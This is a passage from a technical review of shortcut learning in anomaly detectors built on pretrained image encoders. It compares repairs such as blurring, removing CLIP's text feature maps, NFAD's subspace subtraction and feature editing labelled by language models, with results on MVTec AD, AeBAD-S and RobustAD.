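False alarms caused by the traces a hospital leaves in embeddings would be concentrated among that hospital's patients. Suppose ten hospitals each screen 1,000 healthy people, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them at nine hospitals and 50% at the tenth. The overall false alarm rate is 9.5%, which may look tolerable, but reporting only that average would hide the fact that more than half of the 950 false alarms fall on patients of one hospital.

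Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce false alarms but cause more missed abnormalities. *Panda* (2026), a detector for pelvic MRI built on DINOv3, used a cautious threshold so that it would rarely flag healthy images. It passed 95.5% of them but caught only 11.6% of the images with an abnormality.

Setting a separate threshold for each hospital from its own normal scans would work better where the hospital's mark shifts all scores by a similar amount. In the example with hospitals A and B, thresholds of 1 and 3.3 would sort all four patches correctly. Separate thresholds would not help where scores vary among scanners within one hospital, and a small clinic may not have enough confirmed normal scans to set a reliable threshold.

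Missed disease is harder to notice than a false alarm, as with missed defects in a factory. A new scanner with less noise could lower all the anomaly scores, so a detector that kept its old threshold would pass some patients it would have flagged before. No study described here has shown this in a medical detector built on pretrained embeddings. A hospital could check for it by rescanning a set of known diseased slides after every equipment change.

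A shared encoder can also spread one fault to many products. Developers build tools for cancer detection, subtyping and biomarkers on the same few encoders, so a hospital that buys two of these tools may not get independent results. If each tool misses 10% of cancers independently, both will miss the same cancer in 1% of cases. If the misses come from a stain that their shared encoder handles badly, both could miss the same cancer in as many as 10% of cases. Repairing the encoder could also improve every tool built on it, once developers reset the tools' thresholds.

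## Attempts to remove shortcuts

Removing a suspected nuisance factor from a detector also tests whether the factor mattered. If the detector then recovers under changed conditions and performs as before under the old ones, the factor probably caused the errors. Improvement under both conditions is weaker evidence, because the removal may have helped in some other way. Removing something unrelated is a useful comparison, since almost any change to an embedding can affect the results a little.

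### Blurring the images

In the resizing experiment, the detectors did worse when smoother images replaced the noisy ones. Kauffmann and colleagues then put a Gaussian blur in front of each detector, replacing every pixel with a weighted average of the 11 × 11 pixels around it. They added the blur before building the detectors, so it smoothed both the normal training images and the test images. The table gives F1 scores, first with the original shrinking method and then with antialiasing.

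| Detector | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, ℓ1 norm | 0.93 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ2 norm | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ4 norm | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| PatchCore, five categories | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| PatchCore, toothbrushes only | 0.89 → 0.64 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| PatchCore, wood only | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 |

The ℓ1 version of D2Neighbors, the pixel-distance detector, shows the pattern expected of a shortcut, since the blur hardly changed its score on the original images and eliminated the drop on the smoother ones. PatchCore also improved on the original images, from 0.92 to 0.97, so the blur did more than remove a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that blurred images pass through its encoder better and allow a finer model of normal parts. They write that performance on the smoother images improved in every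 category, but PatchCore got slightly worse on wood.

The scores predictably became stable, since a strong blur makes the two versions of an image nearly identical. They also stayed high, which is more informative because it means that most defects in these five categories remain detectable after the blur.

Finer defects might not remain visible after the blur. The paper gives the width of the blur but not its standard deviation, so the following figures assume a standard deviation of two pixels. They come from a separate calculation of how much contrast a pattern keeps at its centre.

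| Pattern in the shrunken image | Contrast left after the blur |
|---|---|
| Speck of one pixel | 4% |
| Defect of 2 × 2 pixels | 14% |
| Long scratch, one pixel wide | 20% |
| Stain of 10 × 10 pixels | 98% |

The same blur reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to 14% of its original value. A long scratch therefore becomes fainter but easier to see against the noise, while a single speck becomes harder to see. This may be why PatchCore detected bent toothbrush bristles so well after the repair. But the blur barely changes broad differences in brightness, so both the scratch and the speck fade relative to them. The five categories are also a favourable sample, since D2Neighbors did well on all of them and a pixel-distance detector does best with large defects.

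### Removing CLIP's response to text

CLIP's shortcut was printed text, which a blur would not reliably remove. Kauffmann and colleagues instead took an early layer of CLIP and removed the feature maps that responded most to text. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. They then repeated the truck experiment with the altered encoder.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy, ordinary trucks | Accuracy, trucks with added logo |
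|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps closed nearly the whole gap without lowering ordinary accuracy, which is good evidence that the response to text caused the extra errors. With 20 maps removed, the logo still made no difference, but accuracy fell for both sets of images, presumably because some of those maps also carried useful information about trucks. The test set has only 400 images, so the rise from 80.5% to 85.0% amounts to 18 trucks. The paper doesn't report the effect of removing five random maps, a comparison that would have made the evidence stronger.

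Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the encoder rather than each classifier or threshold that depends on it, because otherwise someone has to repeat the repair for every new product. But their experiment used supervised classifiers, and they did not try the altered encoder in an anomaly detector.

### Averaging different kinds of detector

The 2020 study by Kauffmann and colleagues proposed a repair that requires no knowledge of the nuisance factor. It combines kernel density estimation, an autoencoder and the deep one-class detector, which had each made different kinds of mistake. They rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, then took the average:

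o(x) = [o_KDE(x) + o_Auto(x) + o_Deep(x)] / 3

Averaging dilutes a high score from a single detector, although they describe it as a soft version of "or", meaning that an image scores high if any of the three detectors finds it unusual. If the three scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently on normal images, their average has a standard deviation of 0.58. An image that scores 4 with one detector and 0 with the others averages 1.33, or 2.3 standard deviations, while an image that scores 4 with all three averages 4, or 6.9 standard deviations.

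Averaging therefore helps when the detectors give high scores to the same defects but are affected by different nuisance factors. But if a dimmer lamp raises all three scores, the average rises too.

On MVTec AD, the deep detector alone had a higher average AUROC than the combination. Kauffmann and colleagues preferred the combination because its Clever Hans score was lower, but a lower AUROC also lowers that score, other things being equal. The combined heatmaps drew on a wider range of features, though they remained fairly far from the true defects. The study didn't include a test under changed conditions, so it can't show whether averaging removed any shortcut.

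### Subtracting the directions of harmless change

In *NFAD* ("nuisance-filtered anomaly detection"), Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) try to remove nuisance factors from the residual of a student–teacher detector. The teacher is a frozen DINOv3 encoder, and the residual r is the difference between the encoder's embedding of a patch and the student's.

To find out how harmless changes affect the embeddings, the researchers alter each normal image without touching its content. Some edits change the brightness, contrast or colour temperature, or add a gradual shadow. Others fill the background with a plain colour or random noise. For each patch, they record how far the edit F moves the DINOv3 embedding z:

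Δz = z(F(x)) − z(x)

The same object appears in both images, so its own features largely cancel out and Δz mostly reflects the edit. Averaging ΔzΔzᵀ over many patches and edits gives a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the embeddings moved most. Cao and colleagues keep 16 directions for the lighting edits and 16 for the background edits, out of the embedding's 768 dimensions. They combine them into a matrix V with 32 perpendicular columns of length 1, and subtract the part of each residual that lies in those directions:

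r′ = r − VVᵀr

The method requires no photographs of defects or of the new conditions. It also leaves the encoder and student unchanged, so the subtraction adds very little computing time.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and new lighting moves each one by 3 along the horizontal axis. The only nuisance direction is then horizontal, so V is the single column (1, 0), and the subtraction sets the first coordinate of each residual to zero.

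| Item | Residual | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound part, new lighting | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Scratched part, old lighting | (1.4, 1.4) | 2 | 1.4 |
| Scratched part, new lighting | (4.4, 1.4) | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Discoloured part, old lighting | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

Before the subtraction, a sound part under the new lighting scores higher than a scratched part under the old lighting. Afterwards, both scratched parts score 1.4 and the sound part scores 0. The subtraction also removes half of the scratch's squared length. The discoloured part can no longer be detected because its fault lies entirely in the nuisance direction.

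### Defects and nuisance factors share directions

The subtraction would be almost free of cost if defects moved embeddings in other directions than lighting and background do. Cao and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of each residual's squared length, or energy, that lies in V:

f = ‖VVᵀr‖² / ‖r‖²

With 32 random directions out of 768, f would average 4.2%. The table also gives the share for the average difference between defective and normal patches. In the last three rows, the nearest normal patch replaces the student, as in a memory-bank detector.

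| Encoder and dataset | Defective patches | Normal patches | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, AeBAD-S | 42.0% | 42.1% | 58.1% |
| DINOv3, MVTec AD | 46.5% | 39.2% | 64.2% |
| DINOv3, VisA | 36.5% | 31.5% | 48.5% |
| DINOv3, MVTec AD, nearest patch | 48.2% | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| DINOv2, MVTec AD, nearest patch | 38.9% | 33.6% | 65.7% |
| WideResNet-50, MVTec AD, nearest patch | 18.5% | 18.5% | 36.5% |

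On the vision transformers, 37% to 48% of the energy in defect residuals lies in V, so the detector can't distinguish a scratch from a shadow by the direction of the residual. An even larger share of the average difference between defective and normal patches lies in V, so the subtraction removes much of what separates the two.

Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because both defects and lighting may move embeddings along the directions that vary most. When the same researchers built V from ordinary variation within images instead of from their edits, AUROC on AeBAD-S was 90.5%, compared with 91.0% with the edits. Most of the benefit thus comes from removing dominant directions of some kind. Lendering and colleagues' SubspaceAD similarly ignores the main directions of variation among normal patches.

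### Why the subtraction still helps

The subtraction shortens defective and normal residuals by similar proportions. On the unshifted part of AeBAD-S, residuals in defective patches were 2.11 times as large as those in normal patches before the subtraction and 2.01 times as large afterwards. Ranking whole images depends more on this ratio than on the original lengths. The subtraction also removes more from images whose scores were inflated by the background or lighting.

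The measurements for normal patches show how well this works for each kind of change. The percentages are increases in residual size relative to the training conditions, calculated from the published sizes.

| Condition | Residual size | Excess before | Excess after |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.426 → 0.331 | – | – |
| New background | 0.526 → 0.364 | 23% | 10% |
| New lighting | 0.511 → 0.383 | 20% | 16% |
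| New viewpoint | 0.467 → 0.363 | 10% | 10% |

The subtraction removed more than half of the excess due to a new background but only a little of the excess due to new lighting. It made no difference for a new viewpoint, which none of the edits imitate. A factory that set its threshold under the training conditions would therefore probably still get extra false alarms. Cao and colleagues don't report this false alarm rate, and they average the AUROCs of the four conditions, so differences in score between conditions don't affect their result.

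Marking the defect's position is harder, because the detector has to compare patches within one image and can't afford to lose the signal from the few that are defective. Cao and colleagues therefore use a gentler subtraction for this task. It relies on the fact that new lighting usually changes the whole image, while most defects are small. For each direction in V, they calculate

ρ = variance of the image averages / variance over all patches

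A value near 1 means the direction mostly distinguishes whole images from each other, and a value near 0 means it mostly distinguishes patches within an image. The method leaves the quarter of directions with the lowest values unchanged.

They also subtract less when the residual is concentrated in a few patches. If e_p is the size of the anomaly signal in patch p and P the number of patches, they measure its spread by

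φ = (Σ e_p)² / (P × Σ e_p²)

This encoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches. φ is 1 if all patches have the same signal and about 0.01 if only two have any. The detector subtracts the selected directions in full when φ is at least as high as in a typical normal image, and subtracts half as much when φ is half that value.

This refinement brought little improvement. On AeBAD-S, it raised pixel-level AUROC from 94.4% to 94.9% but left AU-PRO at 90.6%, and on MVTec AD it lowered AU-PRO from 92.5% to 92.1%. Varying the number of directions gives clearer evidence of the conflict between the two tasks. Increasing it from 8 to 32 per kind of edit raised image-level AUROC from 89.8% to 91.4% but lowered AU-PRO from 91.1% to 90.0%.

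### Results of the subtraction

Cao and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.0% on AeBAD-S, the aero-engine blades photographed under changed conditions, compared with 84.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison and 68.5% for PatchCore. Without the subtraction, their detector scored 86.7%, so the subtraction added 4.3 points. Repeating the training with different random seeds changed the result by only about 0.15 points, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

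The repair did not harm results on standard benchmarks. AUROC rose from 98.3% to 99.0% on MVTec AD and from 98.2% to 98.9% on VisA. On Real-IAD, the complete detector reached 91.5%, half a percentage point below the best methods.

The experiment is less convincing as a test of which nuisance factor mattered. Cao and colleagues also applied artificial corruptions to VisA. At the highest strength they tried, the subtraction raised AUROC by 1.4 points for changed brightness, which the edits had imitated, and by 4.5 points for random noise, which the edits had not imitated. The researchers take the larger gain as evidence that the method generalises. It also suggests that the directions in V aren't specific to the changes used to find them.

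The gain depends heavily on the encoder and the detector. When DINOv2 replaced DINOv3, the subtraction raised AUROC on AeBAD-S from 63.0% to 83.1%, but with the original DINO it added only 0.3 points. Adding the subtraction to PatchCore raised its AUROC from 68.5% to 70.0%, and removing four times as many directions lowered it to 67.7%. Removing that many directions from UniAD, which uses one model for many products, lowered its AUROC from 56.0% to 51.9%. Adding the subtraction to an existing memory-bank detector such as PatchCore will therefore probably help much less than the headline result suggests.

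### Editing the residual one feature at a time

NFAD removes all 32 directions as nuisance, which also removes part of the defect. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) tries to separate nuisance from defect by asking an AI model what each component of the residual represents.

They use PatchCore with a DINOv3 encoder and compute the residual between each patch and its nearest entry in the memory bank. A sparse autoencoder then approximates this residual as a sum of a few features:

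h = TopK(ReLU(Wᵀr)), r̂ = Wh

The columns of W are 64 learned directions, and h measures how strongly each one is present. TopK keeps the four largest values and sets the rest to zero. The researchers train a separate autoencoder for each product, on a calibration set with equal numbers of normal and faulty images.

For each feature, a multimodal language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the patches where the feature is strongest, similar patches where it is absent, and pictures of normal products. The model describes the feature and labels it as an anomaly, a distractor or uncertain. Labelling all 64 features of a product costs about three dollars. On average, the model labelled 22 of them as anomalies and 41 as distractors.

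The detector then sets the distractor features to zero and multiplies the anomaly features by a factor between 1 and 5, which the researchers choose on the calibration set. It adds back the part of the residual that the autoencoder did not capture, and PatchCore scores the edited patch against the same memory bank.

Suppose an undamaged but shiny can has a glare feature of strength 3, and a dented can has a dent feature of strength 2. If we ignore the rest of the residual, PatchCore would give the undamaged can the higher score. If the model labels glare as a distractor and the factor for anomalies is 2, the undamaged can scores 0 and the dented can scores 4. If the model wrongly labels the dent as a distractor too, both cans score 0.

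The table shows AUROC for 40 products from four datasets and for the three products in RobustAD, whose photographs show real changes in conditions. "Labels from calibration data" replaces the language model with a simple rule that treats a feature as an anomaly if it tends to be stronger in the faulty calibration images. In the random version, the researchers edited as many features as the language model had selected.

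| Method | 40 products, ordinary | 40 products, corrupted | RobustAD, ordinary | RobustAD, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.8724 | 0.8066 | 0.8745 | 0.6069 |
| Distractors removed only | 0.8808 | 0.8126 | 0.8842 | 0.6496 |
| Distractors removed, anomalies amplified | 0.8857 | 0.8210 | 0.9056 | 0.6599 |
| Labels from calibration data | 0.8811 | 0.8190 | 0.8910 | 0.5638 |
| Random features edited | 0.8545 | not given here | 0.8906 | 0.6062 |

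The full method raised AUROC by 1.3 points on ordinary images and 1.4 points on corrupted ones. The gain on ordinary images amounts to correcting about a tenth of the pairs in which a sound image had received a higher anomaly score than a faulty one. But the corruptions still lowered AUROC by about 6.5 points, almost the same as before, so the method did not make PatchCore noticeably less sensitive to them.

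Most of the 5.3-point gain on RobustAD under changed conditions comes from circuit boards, where AUROC rose from well below chance (0.39) to near chance (0.52). Metal parts and piles of packets each gained less than 2 points.

The comparison with random edits is good evidence that the choice of features matters. It is less clear whether a language model is needed, since the simple rule did almost as well on the 40 products. On RobustAD under changed conditions, the language model's labels improved PatchCore, while the rule made it worse. This would be expected if the rule had learned accidental differences between the normal and faulty calibration images, but three products are too few to be sure.

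The gain is probably small partly because the autoencoder's features miss much of the residual. When De Santis and colleagues discarded those features and scored only what the autoencoder had failed to capture, AUROC on the 40 products was still 0.8697. The method never edits this uncaptured part, which protects unfamiliar defects from being mislabeled but also leaves any nuisance factors there in place.

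### How reliable the labels are

Nobody knows the correct label for each feature, so De Santis and colleagues tested the labels indirectly by removing one feature at a time and measuring how the anomaly scores changed. Removing a feature labelled as an anomaly lowered the scores of faulty images more than those of normal ones, while removing one labelled as a distractor lowered both by similar amounts. The labels are therefore informative on average, though individual ones can be wrong.

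Language models often disagreed on how to label features. On ten products, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 4 gave the same label to 81% of features, but Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 agreed on only 68%. If each feature has one correct label, at least one of these last two models mislabeled at least 16% of the features. The edits still raised average AUROC with all three models, so the method can work despite a fair number of labeling errors.

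A single wrong label can still remove the only feature that responds to a rare crack. The detector will then miss that crack on every part, even though AUROC may hardly change. The study reports no false negative rates for individual defect types. It found no benefit with the WideResNet-50 encoder that PatchCore normally uses, where average AUROC on five products fell by 0.2 points.

Another limitation is that the method needs faulty images. The calibration sets for the 40 products had a median of only 20 images, half of them faulty, but a new production line may not have even ten examples of defects. Using faulty images also means that the detector no longer learns from normal examples only.

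### Encoders trained to recognise faults

The methods described so far leave a general encoder mostly unchanged and correct its output. *ADPretrain* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the mismatch starts in pretraining, because training on everyday photographs doesn't involve telling normal from faulty. It therefore adds a stage of training on Real-IAD, a collection of 99,721 normal and 51,329 faulty images of industrial products, with the defects outlined.

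The original encoder still produces the embeddings. For each patch, the method finds the nearest embedding in a set of normal reference images and subtracts it from the patch's embedding. A small transformer network learns to transform this residual. Yao and colleagues train on residuals so that the network also works on products outside Real-IAD, because they expect residuals to differ less between products than embeddings do.

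The training uses two losses. One increases the angle between normal and faulty residuals, measured from the centre of the normal ones. It also keeps each residual close to that of an altered copy of the same image, with changed colours, in greyscale or blurred. The other loss acts on length. For a normal residual x it is

L = e^d × log(1 + e^d), with d = √(‖x‖² + 1) − 1 − 0.4

The loss is about 0.4 for a normal residual of length 0.5 and about 11 for one of length 3, so training mainly pulls in the normal patches that lie far out. A similar term pushes faulty patches outwards until they are a set distance beyond the normal ones.

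Yao and colleagues replaced the features in five existing detectors and reported consistent improvements across five datasets and five encoders. These gains could come from a stronger response to defects, a weaker response to nuisance factors, or both. Separating these effects would require changing a nuisance factor alone, as in the resizing experiment. The fine-tuned pathology encoders offer more direct evidence, since researchers measured how much hospital information the encoders retained.

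### When the presumed nuisance is the fault

Every repair except averaging requires deciding what is irrelevant, and that decision can be wrong for a particular product. MVTec AD includes capsules with a faulty imprint and pills with the wrong colour. A detector that ignores text or colour would be worse at finding these defects.

| Repair | What the operator must know or supply | If the presumed nuisance is the fault |
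|---|---|---|
| Blur | That real faults are coarser than the noise | Fine faults fade before they reach the encoder |
| Removing text maps | That text is irrelevant, and which maps respond to it | Misprints become harder to detect |
| Averaging detectors | Several detectors with different weaknesses | The fault still counts, but less if only one detector responds to it |
| NFAD | Which changes to an image are harmless | A fault that resembles them loses much of its score |
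| Editing sparse features | Some faulty images and a description of normal products | The detector ignores any feature wrongly labelled as a distractor |
| ADPretrain | A large labelled collection, and which alterations are harmless | The result depends on whether the collection includes such faults |

Red PANDA needs every training image to be labeled for the nuisance factor. This is easy for the camera or the hospital, which are usually recorded, but difficult for an unexpected reflection.

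NFAD is the easiest of these methods to adapt to a product, because the operator can drop an edit from the list. A bakery that wants to detect burnt biscuits could leave out the changes in brightness and colour and keep the changes in background. The repaired detector may still miss some burnt biscuits, because background edits also affect the embeddings of nearby patches and produce directions that overlap with those of many defects. The only way to find out is to test it on burnt biscuits.

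Published tests rarely include such cases. They usually apply a harmless change and check whether the detector ignores it, so a repair can score well by removing as much as possible. A fairer test would pair each harmless change with a fault that looks similar, such as a dim photograph of a good biscuit with a normally lit photograph of a burnt one.

An engineer could also keep what the repair subtracts and use it as a second score. A new lamp would raise this score for every item on the line, while discolouration would raise it only for the affected item. The engineer could then tell the two apart by comparing each item's score with those of the items photographed just before and after it, although this would fail if an oven fault burned the whole batch.
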